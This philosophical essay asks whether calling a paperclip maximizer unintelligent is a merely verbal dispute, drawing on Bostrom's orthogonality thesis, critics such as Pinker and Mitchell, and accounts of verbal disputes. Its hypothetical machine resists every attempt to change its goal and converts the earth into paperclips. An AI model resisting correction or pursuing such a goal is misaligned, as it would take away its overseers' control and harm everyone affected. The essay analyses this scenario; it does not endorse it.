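# Is it merely a verbal dispute to call a goal-indifferent optimizer unintelligent?

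## The claim that a truly intelligent agent would not pursue a stupid goal

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary machine, far more capable than any human, whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and computer scientists use it to argue about how intelligence relates to goals. Some hold that people could build such a machine, perhaps by accident, and that it would be extremely dangerous because cities and human bodies contain matter it could turn into paperclips. Others find the story absurd because they think a machine that clever would realize that filling the universe with paperclips is stupid. The first group usually replies that the machine would go on making paperclips whether or not we call it unintelligent.

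### The machine and the thesis behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, with a single, completely arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. A well-meaning team of programmers gives it this goal through a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It resists with all its might any attempt to change its goal.

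An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If the machine spends a year buying steelworks, steel is an instrumental goal, which it would drop if it found a cheaper material. Paperclips are its final goal, because it doesn't make them as a means to anything else. Buying steelworks would be a stupid instrumental goal if some other purchase led to more paperclips, and everybody in the debate agrees that an intelligent agent avoids such mistakes. They disagree about whether a final goal can be stupid, and whether intelligence would prevent an agent from having a stupid one.

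The paperclip maximizer is the best-known example of a goal-indifferent optimizer, a system that finds effective ways to reach whatever final goal it has without judging whether the goal is worth reaching. Such a system may still pursue its goal relentlessly.

Nine years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the general claim that implies such a system is possible, and called it the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that an agent, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, could in principle have "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent.

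The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently desired to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Both exceptions concern whether an agent can store or keep a goal, not whether the goal is good. The thesis is also a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that it may still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence the goal its designers want.

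Whether this claim is true depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. His example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. This man prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could still plan flawlessly to get what he prefers.

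Bostrom handles morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them must act on them, an agent could still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty full understanding requires. He defines intelligence narrowly because planning ability matters most for working out what a system would do, whether or not its conduct counts as rational or right. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which defends the orthogonality thesis, compares it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but says the thesis applies more narrowly and uses "normatively thinner" terms, meaning words that carry less approval or blame.

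### The objection

Some people object that a truly intelligent agent could not, or would not, pursue a stupid final goal.

The claim has intuitive appeal. A superintelligence that turned a galaxy into paperclips would know that paperclips are for holding paper together, that these had no paper to hold and no one to read it, and that every creature able to enjoy anything had died to make room for them. If it can discover new physics but cannot conclude from these facts that the project is pointless, it seems to lack something central to intelligence. If it does reach that conclusion and carries on anyway, something else seems to be wrong with it.

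Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who then chaired the company Novamente, raised this objection in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). The dialogue was with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. The two started from similar definitions of intelligence. Goertzel's working definition was "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which leaves the choice of goal open. By that standard, a system that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse could be highly intelligent. But Goertzel said there was also a sense in which this was "a STUPID goal", one "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos". He wanted an account of intelligence that included this distinction, and he admitted that he did not have one.

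When Muehlhauser pressed him on what "stupid" meant, Goertzel gave a rough first answer. He said that if you built a highly intelligent system, let it interact flexibly with the world, and let it change its top-level goals in the light of experience, you would be "very unlikely to wind up with a system that had this goal". Part of his reason was that pursuing explicit goals takes a great deal of computation, so real intelligent systems might run partly on processes that no explicit goal governs, and might drift away from some goals and toward others. He acknowledged that he had no rigorous argument for this, and complained that the other side had none for its view either.

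This claim is a forecast, and it could prove true or false whatever anyone means by "intelligent". Goertzel made it more precise in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), where he answered Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with an "Interdependency Thesis": in the actual world, different levels of intelligence go with different probabilities of having various goals. He thought a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would very likely end up with "some different, less idiotic goal". In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) allowed that the orthogonality thesis might be true in principle on some readings of its terms. He replied that thermodynamics also permits, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and asked why anyone should care whether the thesis is true in that sense.

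In the 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the paperclip scenario "self-refuting". He argues that it assumes an AI brilliant enough to turn one element into another and rewire people's brains, yet "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc" through simple misunderstandings. Finding the action that best serves several competing goals, he writes, "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces, he says a system that single-mindedly made paperclips, oblivious to every other goal, such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid".

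Yet in the same essay Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal and says that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", a sentence Bostrom could have written. This statement and the one about conflicting goals already appear together in the version he published a year earlier, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He uses the first against people who fear that clever machines will naturally want to dominate, and the second against people who fear a paperclip maximizer.

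Pinker's and Bostrom's positions can be reconciled, though doing so weakens Pinker's objection. Pinker is mostly thinking of a machine that misreads an instruction from people. Such a machine serves those people badly, and it is fair to call it stupid. Bostrom's machine misreads nothing. Its only final goal is to make paperclips, so it has no other final goal to weigh against that one. Pinker's argument applies to this machine only if having a single final goal is enough to make a system unintelligent, which looks like a decision about how to use the word. Pinker also argues that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a machine and put it in charge. That argument concerns the good sense of the builders and does not depend on the meaning of "intelligent".

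Goertzel and Pinker are not alone; the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has pressed a similar objection against her colleague Stuart Russell.

### The standard reply

The usual response is that the objection only changes the meaning of a word. Muehlhauser gave Goertzel this response almost at once. He granted that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, but said that "stupid" in that sense is not the opposite of "intelligent" as either of them had defined it.

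In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article last updated in 2025, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a machine's danger does not depend on whether we call it intelligent. If a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that surround a star to collect its energy, a definition of intelligence "contrived to exclude paperclip maximization" would not change what it does or how powerful it is. He also responds to the suspicion that a silly goal must lead to silly planning. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would do the relevant science and remember to eat. Yudkowsky argues that if humans can plan well for paperclips when paid, a machine could plan equally well without being paid, because paperclips are its goal.

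Goertzel told Muehlhauser that insisting on keeping the two senses of "stupid" apart meant insisting that everyone accept Muehlhauser's opinion on "the ultimate meaning of intelligence". Muehlhauser replied that his definition was only a stipulation and that he was happy to use others. This part of their disagreement was about a word, and Goertzel seems to have cared more about the word than Muehlhauser did.

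But the reply does not answer Goertzel's forecast. If capable machines tend to abandon goals like making paperclips, the danger is smaller than Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe, however we define intelligence. Yudkowsky recognizes this and lists the forecast separately, as one of several "inevitablist" theses. In it, an AI built to make paperclips reflects on its goal, rejects it as stupid and comes to value all sapient life instead. He considers this a false claim about machines, and his arguments against it do not rest on a definition.

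### Three senses of "intelligent"

Much of the confusion comes from sliding between three meanings of the word.

- In the **instrumental sense**, an agent is intelligent if it is good at finding means to given ends, whatever the ends are. This is the sense Bostrom stipulates.
- In the **reflective sense**, an intelligent agent can also examine its own final goals and revise them.
- In the **evaluative sense**, an intelligent agent also judges soundly which final goals deserve pursuit, and pursues those.

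A paperclip maximizer can be arbitrarily intelligent in the instrumental sense of being good at achieving its goals, but it is unintelligent by definition in the evaluative sense, which requires worthwhile goals, provided that turning the universe into paperclips is not worthwhile.

Critics of the paperclip story are drawing on an established evaluative sense of "intelligent". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) classes intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it. This partly supports the critics' understanding of the word. But one can approve of a burglar's ingenuity without approving of burglary, so the approval need not extend to final goals.

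Bostrom has not always used "intelligence" in a narrow sense. His 2003 definition of superintelligence lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which the machine outperforms the best human brains, and a reader could reasonably think that wisdom includes some sense of what is worth doing. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have since based an argument on this kind of shift between narrow and broader senses of the word.

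People who make the objection often say that real intelligence includes wisdom about goals. This could mean intelligence in the reflective sense or the evaluative one, and an agent can be far from the second even if it has the first. A paperclip maximizer that can inspect and rewrite everything about itself might consider adopting a different final goal, such as the welfare of all sapient life. It would estimate how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and keep its old goal because the new one would lead to fewer. Bostrom made the general point in 2003 that an agent assesses its options, including changing its goal, by the goal it has at the time. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and is still against them.

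The machine examined its final goal and confirmed it by estimating how many paperclips would result, without considering whether paperclips were worth making. Even an agent that revises its goal need not judge what the goal is worth. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to delete part of its goals if that part takes up storage and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision.

Bostrom acknowledges that the argument applies only to an agent with a definite, clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and ideals and often cannot say what their top goal is, so their reflection may work quite differently, and a machine like them in this respect might not hold on to its goals so firmly. Still, one possible agent that reflects and keeps its goal of making paperclips is enough to show that the two senses differ.

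An agent can also judge well without acting on its judgement. In 2003 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. He also thought that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. If so, a machine might write the best book on ethics ever produced because doing so led to more paperclips, and then go back to making paperclips. The evaluative sense of "intelligent" therefore has to include pursuing worthwhile goals as well as recognizing them.

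To see whether the two sides disagree only about what to call a machine, imagine one that plans better than any human engineer, can inspect and rewrite its own goals, and makes paperclips. Pinker's phrase "artificially stupid" suggests an objector who expects this machine to do exactly what Bostrom expects, but won't call it intelligent. Goertzel's forecast suggests an objector who doubts that anybody could build it, or who expects it to give up paperclips before long.

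## What makes a dispute merely verbal

The usual example of a verbal dispute is still one that the American philosopher William James described in *Pragmatism* (1907), in which a group of people quarrel over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks quickly around a tree, and the squirrel on the trunk keeps moving too, so that the trunk stays between them. Both face the tree the whole time. David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with this example.

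James told the group that the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". In one sense, you go round something by passing from the north of it to the east, south, west and then north again, which the man does. In another sense, you go round something by being first in front of it, then on its right, behind it, on its left and finally in front again. The man doesn't do this, because the squirrel turns as he walks and always faces him from the other side of the trunk. James said that once they made this distinction, there was "no occasion for any farther dispute."

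The quarrel ends because nobody in the group was wrong about where the man or the squirrel was at any moment. Once they distinguish the two senses of "go round", they all accept that the man goes round the squirrel in the compass sense but not in the other. Most disagreements can't be settled this way. For example, distinguishing senses of "murderer" won't help two people who disagree about whether the defendant in a murder trial held the knife.

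Suppose Omar and Ruth agree on everything about a paperclip maximizer except whether to call it intelligent. Both expect it to plan better than any human being, to turn the earth into paperclips and never to change its goal. They agree that this would be a catastrophe, and on how bad it would be. Omar says the maximizer is intelligent, and Ruth says it isn't. Omar is using the word in the instrumental sense and Ruth in the evaluative sense, so a machine with a worthless goal doesn't meet her standard, however well it plans.

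In *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, Knoll (2021) finds wide agreement that in a merely verbal dispute, the speakers have no relevant disagreement about what they are discussing, and they use at least one key expression differently. Omar and Ruth's dispute meets both conditions. But philosophers spell out the conditions in different ways, and small changes to the story are enough to make their accounts conflict.

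### Meaning and deference

Chalmers accepts it as a useful sign of a verbal dispute that the parties agree about everything once each replaces the contested word with their own definition. But he points out that people often can't define their words. In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus may agree about whales and differ only over "fish", even if neither can define the word clearly. Omar and Ruth would probably struggle to define "intelligent" too.

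A more careful proposal distinguishes the proposition a sentence states from the words that state it. Chalmers calls a dispute narrowly verbal when one party uses a sentence to assert a proposition *p*, the other uses the sentence's negation to deny a different proposition *q*, and both accept *p* and reject *q*. So far, Omar and Ruth's dispute fits this description. Omar asserts that the machine is good at finding means to its goal, and Ruth accepts this. Ruth denies that it soundly judges which goals deserve pursuit and pursues those, and Omar denies this too.

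People usually intend to use a word as everyone around them does. In what Chalmers calls the deferential squirrel case, both parties mean by "go round" whatever their community means by it, and the community has a single meaning. One party therefore asserts the proposition that the other denies, and one of them is wrong. Their dispute isn't narrowly verbal, though it seems exactly as pointless as it would if they meant different things.

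Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes a more ordinary example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German speaker with good English replies that there are far fewer, because he assumes that "billion" means the same as the German *Billion*, a number a thousand times larger. Because he intends to speak ordinary English, he has said something false about the world's population, even though he has no false belief about its size.

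The same could happen to Ruth. Suppose that she and Omar both mean by "intelligent" whatever English speakers mean by it, and that English speakers have settled on the instrumental sense. Ruth's statement would then be false. She could learn this from a good enough dictionary, but she couldn't learn anything about the machine from it.

Chalmers therefore offers a broader definition, on which a dispute over a sentence is broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute "arises wholly in virtue of this disagreement". "In virtue of" means that the disagreement about meaning explains the dispute, not just that it helped to cause it. If an argument about a word made two people enemies, and they then began to contradict each other about the weather out of hostility, their dispute about the weather would not be verbal.

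A rough way to apply the definition is to ask whether the dispute would end if the parties agreed on what the word means. If Ruth adopted Omar's meaning, she would call the machine intelligent and the dispute would end. It would also end if Omar adopted hers, because he would stop calling the machine intelligent. Chalmers warns that this test is only an approximation, since agreeing about a word might make two people cooperative enough to settle a factual disagreement too.

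The approximation may still be better than the definition. Cohnitz objects that the definition works best if everyone who uses a word has beliefs, at least tacit ones, about what it means, and young children use words long before they can think about them. He also notes that the German speaker's beliefs about meaning may be correct. If "billion" means the same as in English when the German speaker says it, then on many theories it also means that in his thoughts. He would then correctly believe that "seven billion" means seven billion, and it is hard to say what he and the American disagree about. Asking what they would say if they used the word alike avoids at least the first difficulty.

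Eli Hirsch handles deference differently, by imagining one community where everybody talks as Omar does and another where everybody talks as Ruth does. As Chalmers paraphrases the test, the dispute is verbal if Omar and Ruth, living in these communities and interpreting each other correctly, would agree that both speak the truth in their own language. They would agree, so their dispute is verbal by this test. Deference is no longer a problem, because Ruth would now be deferring to people who talk like her.

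But Chalmers argues that Hirsch's test misses verbal disputes that come from careless thinking. Two people agree that Sue said something false that she believed. One says Sue lied, briefly assuming that any false statement is a lie, then withdraws the charge after thinking about what lying is. Chalmers counts the dispute as verbal. Hirsch's test apparently does not, because the accuser need not have been deferring to anyone about what the word means. The accuser meant by "lie" what most of us mean but misapplied it, and a whole community of people like the accuser would misapply it too.

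Ruth might be in the same position. If someone asked her about a brilliant and ruthless general, she might notice that she has always called such people intelligent without approving of anything they wanted, and take back what she said about the machine. In that case she had Omar's concept all along. Chalmers would still call their dispute verbal, but by Hirsch's test Ruth would apparently have made an ordinary mistake.

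Hirsch also says, more simply, that a dispute is merely verbal if each side can plausibly interpret the other as speaking a language in which the other's sentences are true. Kocurek notes in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* that a fair amount depends on the word "plausibly". Someone who called the paperclip maximizer harmless would be right if "harmless" meant "fond of paperclips". Hirsch excludes such readings partly by a principle of charity, on which a good interpretation makes people's statements reasonably accurate, and he leaves open what else might make an interpretation plausible.

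### What the conversation is about

Carrie Jenkins's 2014 definition focuses on the topic of the conversation. Two parties have a merely verbal dispute if and only if they are engaged in a sincere prima facie dispute (one that looks like a dispute at first glance), they "do not disagree over the subject matter(s)" of it, and they merely appear to disagree "owing to their divergent uses of some relevant portion of language". The sincerity condition excludes, for example, actors quarrelling on a stage.

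By this definition, Omar and Ruth's dispute is merely verbal if its subject is what the machine would do and how bad that would be. But somebody could say that the subject is the machine's intelligence, and that they disagree about that. Kocurek raises the same worry about Pluto. Two people who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet might seem to share the subject of Pluto's planethood, and if we always allow such subjects, no dispute is ever merely verbal. Jenkins lets context determine the subject, but Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, objects that Jenkins's account gives no principled way to work it out.

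Balcerak Jackson (2014), in *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness*, looks for a shared question instead. He treats mere verbalness as a defect in a conversation that arises when the parties differ about which question they are immediately discussing. Omar is discussing how good the machine is at getting what it wants, while Ruth is discussing whether it has the sense to want something worthwhile. But one could propose "Is it intelligent?" as the question they share, so this account faces some of the same difficulty that arose about subjects.

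His paper also points out that when two parties are addressing different questions, both questions may be substantive, which people who dismiss disputes as verbal tend to forget. Ruth's question leads to a serious one about whether a mind could reason superbly about everything else and fail to see that its goal was worthless. Showing that she and Omar are talking past each other doesn't answer it.

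### Whether the speakers understand each other

Vermeulen's 2018 account rests on speaker's meaning, which is what a speaker intends to get across. This can differ from what the words mean in the language, as it does when the German speaker says "billion". On this account, a dispute is merely verbal when one party asserts a sentence and the other denies it, but what each means doesn't conflict with anything the other means or believes. Each party must also take the other to be denying what they themselves mean.

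Under this second requirement, the dispute is merely verbal only if Omar thinks Ruth is denying that the machine plans well, and Ruth thinks Omar is crediting it with good judgement about goals. Such misreadings are easy to imagine. For example, Omar might repeat Yudkowsky's argument that people could plan perfectly well to make paperclips if somebody paid them enough, even though Ruth never doubted it.

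Suppose instead that Omar and Ruth have explained themselves and each knows exactly what the other means, but Omar still says that the machine is intelligent and Ruth still says that it isn't. By Vermeulen's account, the dispute is no longer merely verbal. Cohnitz agrees: "You cannot talk past one another and know it." Chalmers's definition and Hirsch's test require no misunderstanding, so they still count the dispute as verbal. Under the definitions of Jenkins and Balcerak Jackson, the answer depends on whether Omar and Ruth are now talking about the word itself. If they are, they have a real disagreement about a shared subject. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic negotiation when it concerns how people should use the word.

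Kocurek calls a dispute merely verbal when it comes from a misunderstanding, and wholly verbal when it comes from a difference over how to use words. To show that a wholly verbal dispute doesn't require ignorance, he imagines two gods who know everything about Pluto and about how English speakers use "planet". They can still disagree about whether to call Pluto a planet.

Miller builds on Jenkins's definition but replaces her "subject matter" with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's notion of common ground. Something is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. In Miller's account, a sincere dispute is merely verbal when one party expresses *p* and the other *q*, both propositions are already common ground, and differences in how the parties use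 language keep them from noticing this. The parties must also not intend to disagree about language.

Miller's example is set in a Dublin pub in 2016. Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote. Evan, at the other end of a long table, corrects him, saying it was 69.8%. Aidan is talking about the Alaska primary and Evan about the one in Hawaii. Both are right, and each knows both results. Miller points out that Vermeulen's account can't cover this case because the two speakers don't use the same sentence.

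Miller's account has an awkward consequence if we take the definition of common ground literally. Suppose Omar and Ruth are strangers arguing online. Each accepts that the machine would plan superbly, but Omar doesn't yet believe that Ruth accepts it, so it isn't common ground between them. Their dispute then wouldn't be merely verbal until they knew more about each other's views, even though they are already talking past each other. However, Miller allows that speakers can accept things implicitly, and that may cover people who have read the same description of the machine.

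The accounts also differ over devil's advocates. If Omar secretly shares Ruth's usage and defends the instrumental sense only to make his students think, Jenkins's definition excludes the dispute as insincere, though she adds that it would be merely verbal if he meant it. Miller considers it sincere enough to accept a claim for the length of the conversation.

Becker (2022), in *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, explains such divergences by distinguishing talking past each other from not really disagreeing. Both deserve to be called verbal disputes, and either can occur without the other. Once Omar and Ruth have explained themselves, they no longer talk past each other, yet they still agree about the machine. Becker concludes that the dispute about verbal disputes is itself verbal. That seems right for much of the dispute, so anyone who calls the argument about paperclip maximizers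 merely verbal should say whether the parties have misunderstood each other or disagree only about the word.

### The same sentence in different mouths

This analysis covers only the dispute between Omar and Ruth. It doesn't follow that every dispute over "The paperclip maximizer is intelligent" is verbal. As Chalmers insists, whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on who is having it and what else they agree about.

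Clara also says that the machine isn't intelligent. Like Omar, she uses the word in the instrumental sense, but she thinks that anything so single-minded would plan badly and soon run out of steel. She and Omar disagree about what the machine could do, not about words, and one of them is wrong about how dangerous it is.

Clara and Ruth agree on the sentence and might think they are on the same side, but Ruth expects the machine to destroy the world and Clara expects it to fail. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement, where people seem to agree only because they mean different things. It is at least as troublesome as a verbal dispute, and harder to notice because people seldom examine why they agree.

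Many real disputes fall between these cases. A dispute is partly verbal when it arises partly from a disagreement about meaning and partly from one about something else. Suppose Ruth keeps her evaluative sense of the word but comes to share Clara's doubts about the machine's planning. If Omar adopted Ruth's meaning, he would agree with her that the machine isn't intelligent. If Ruth adopted Omar's meaning, they would still disagree, because she doubts the machine's planning and he doesn't. In the simplest version of Kocurek's account, a disagreement is partly verbal when it disappears under one speaker's interpretation but remains under the other's.

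The exchange between Muehlhauser and Goertzel was also partly verbal. They disagreed over the word "stupid" and over Goertzel's forecast that capable machines would tend to give up silly goals.

### What turns on it

People often test whether a dispute is verbal by asking what difference its outcome would make. For James's group it makes none, because the man and the squirrel move the same way whatever anyone calls it. Chalmers thinks verbal disputes are pointless in a distinctive way and uses this pointlessness as a guide to finding them, though he doesn't try to define it. Omar and Ruth's dispute looks verbal by this test, because no factory or person fares differently if one of them wins.

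Sometimes, however, the choice of word has serious consequences. Lawyers may agree about every detail of what an interrogator did to a prisoner and still disagree about whether it was torture. The answer may decide whether anyone goes to prison, and it may affect how the public regards the act, since "torture" condemns as well as describes. Chalmers says such a dispute may be verbal but isn't *merely* verbal. Sales tax provides another example. New York charges nearly 9% on sandwiches, and Kocurek reports that the official tax bulletin counts burritos as sandwiches. A restaurant owner who protests knows as much about burritos as the tax office does, but has money at stake.

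"Intelligent" could become a word of this kind. If a law required a licence for every intelligent machine, Ruth's usage would exempt the paperclip maximizer, and she and Omar would have good reason to go on arguing.

A dispute can also be pointless without being verbal. In Chalmers's example, two people disagree about whether the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi contain an odd or even number of odd digits. They mean the same thing by every word and one of them is right, but it is hard to think of anything that could depend on the answer. A dispute can be pointless even when the parties know that they are arguing about how to use a word. Knoll notes that if the two meanings serve the purpose equally well, there may be no reason to prefer either.

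Someone who says it doesn't matter whether a paperclip maximizer is intelligent may have noticed a verbal dispute, or may just not care about the answer. Chalmers's method of elimination is a more direct test, in which the parties stop using the contested word and see whether they can still state a disagreement.

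## Removing the word and restating the claim

When two people are arguing over a sentence and somebody suspects that they disagree only about what one of its words means, Chalmers would have them remove the word and restate the claim without it.

1. Bar the word. Neither of them may use it, or mention it in order to discuss what it means.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that one of them accepts and the other rejects, and make sure that they aren't just using its words differently.
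3. Check that this new disagreement is part of the original one.
4. If the new sentence might hide a verbal dispute of its own, bar the suspect word in it too and start again.

If the two sides can find a sentence that restates their disagreement without the word "intelligent", their dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least they have a closely related disagreement that is real. If they can't find one, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless they have run out of simpler words in which to state it. Chalmers treats finding a sentence as strong evidence and failing to find one as weaker evidence, which seems right, since people may not look hard enough. He also bars undisputed synonyms, which saves time because replacing "intelligent" with "brainy" would leave the dispute unchanged.

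The third step is needed because people who argue about a paperclip maximizer probably disagree about many other things too, such as the future price of steel. Chalmers counts a new disagreement as part of the old one if parties who agreed that the new sentence was true would (if reasonable) agree that the old one was true, and likewise for false. A more natural test would be whether the new disagreement helps to explain the old one, but that requires a view about which disagreements are more basic, and philosophers dispute this.

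Suppose two jurors disagree about whether the defendant is a murderer and whether he held the knife, but agree about everything else. If both came to believe that he held it, both would call him a murderer, and if both came to believe that he didn't, neither would. Changing their minds about something unrelated, such as the price of steel, would not affect their verdicts. Their disagreement about the knife is therefore part of their disagreement about whether he is a murderer.

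Chalmers excludes sentences that meet both conditions only because they settle how to use the word. He imagines two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, and who accept the president of the astronomical society as the judge of what "planet" means. If they also disagree about who the president is, finding out will end their argument without teaching them anything about Pluto.

He also warns that the method is a heuristic, or rough guide. It can't serve as a definition of a verbal dispute, because anybody who follows the second step must already be able to recognize one. People can use it to judge unclear cases with the help of clear ones, but it sometimes goes wrong. Chalmers describes one kind of failure abstractly, and Omar and Ruth can supply the details. They agree that the paperclip maximizer plans well and has a worthless goal, and they differ only over the word "intelligent".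 Suppose they also disagree about who built it:

- Omar thinks that a laboratory in Zurich built it. He thinks nobody else is competent, so he would doubt the machine's planning if he learned that it came from anywhere else.
- Ruth thinks that the Zurich laboratory had nothing to do with it. She trusts that laboratory to build machines with good judgement about goals, so she would think better of this one's judgement if she learned that it came from there.

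Both parties would call the machine intelligent if they agreed that it came from Zurich, and neither would if they agreed that it didn't. By the test, their disagreement about who built it is part of their dispute over whether it is intelligent, even though that dispute is wholly verbal. Chalmers expects such cases to be uncommon, because the parties must disagree about both a fact and what it is evidence for. He also thinks they matter little in practice, since the parties end up discussing a real question.

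### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky described a similar technique in his 2008 essay *Taboo Your Words*. He named the technique after the party game Taboo, in which you get your partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. For "baseball", he suggested describing a group conflict in which people whack a thrown spheroid with a long wooden cylinder and run between four safe positions.

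In his main example, Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. When they stop using the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says that nobody has an auditory experience, and both can be true.

Yudkowsky also uses the technique to find disagreements hidden by a shared word. He guesses that if you asked a group of futurists whether we would have artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate themselves on their consensus. If you then asked them to describe what they expected to see without using "artificial intelligence", "computers" or "think", their answers might be very different. He also refers readers to AI researcher Shane Legg's list of 71 definitions of "intelligence".

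Yudkowsky's rules about new words are stricter than Chalmers's. In a follow-up essay, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, he says you must not invent a new word or phrase that does the job of the old one. The aim is to "zoom in on your map, not rename the cities". Chalmers's subscript method, by contrast, deliberately gives the parties new terms. Yudkowsky's rule takes more work to follow, but it makes cheating harder. Without it, Ruth could call the machine "unsapient" instead and continue the argument unchanged.

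The two also ask for different kinds of statement. Yudkowsky wants people to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms", while Chalmers will accept any sentence that the parties really disagree about. This makes little difference in most arguments about machines, but it could matter in this one. Two people could agree on everything a paperclip maximizer will do and how every part of it works, and still disagree about whether it is making a mistake in wanting paperclips. Anyone who followed Yudkowsky's instructions strictly might conclude that they agreed, because their descriptions would be identical.

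### Russell and Mitchell

In February 2021, Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated a motion that ranked "the quest for true AI" among the great existential risks "of our time", meaning risks that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. Russell spoke for the motion and Mitchell against it (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research group on whose council Mitchell sat, published a short summary of the exchange between Russell and Mitchell. Russell compared AI to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his family. He argued that a machine with one fixed objective, such as getting people to click on a web page, gives no weight to anything else. Mitchell replied that superintelligence was far off, and that seven decades of research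 had shown AI to be much harder than people thought. She thought the risks that deserved attention were surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems.

According to a listener's post, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Russell and Mitchell spent a significant part of the debate on what "intelligence" means. Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we meant even if our instructions were incomplete. In her view, a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and it would be wrong to credit it with superhuman intelligence. Russell answered with the orthogonality thesis, and added that it seems very difficult to write down everything we consider good as a single objective.

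The listener then applied Yudkowsky's technique to the word "intelligent". Without the word, Russell seemed to be talking about machines that can flexibly influence the future in the service of many different goals, and Mitchell about machines that are friendly, benevolent or helpful. The listener thought Mitchell's usage might even be closer to ordinary English, since we might hesitate to call even a powerful corporation intelligent if it pursued a short-sighted goal very effectively. The post concludes that the two did not really disagree about powerful machines or their dangers.

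Mitchell's published work suggests that she and Russell disagree about more than a word, though the exchange, as the listener reports it, can reasonably be read as a verbal dispute. We can see what disagreement remains by removing the words one at a time from the claim that a truly intelligent machine would not burn up the energy of the universe to do a simple task.

If Mitchell can't use "intelligent", she can't use "smart" either, because it is close to a synonym. "Rational" is more complicated. In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell quotes Russell's definition of an intelligent entity as, roughly, one that "chooses actions that are expected to achieve its objectives", given what it has perceived. Many people would define "rational" the same way, and in that sense Russell can call the machine perfectly rational. If Mitchell meant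 that a rational agent also responds to good reasons that have nothing to do with its objectives, she would have to say so without using that word, and Russell might or might not agree that such reasons exist.

"Wise" and "stupid" are easier to give up, because neither word helps predict what the machine would do. Russell can accept that the machine isn't wise, since an unwise and very powerful machine is what he fears. He can also accept that burning up the universe is stupid by human standards.

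Russell can still state his whole position without any of the five words. He thinks that people could build a machine that gets past almost any obstacle in pursuit of an objective that leaves out most of what they value. He illustrated the point with a self-driving car in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Making the car a better driver, he wrote, doesn't mean it will start refusing to go to addresses that are divisible by 17.

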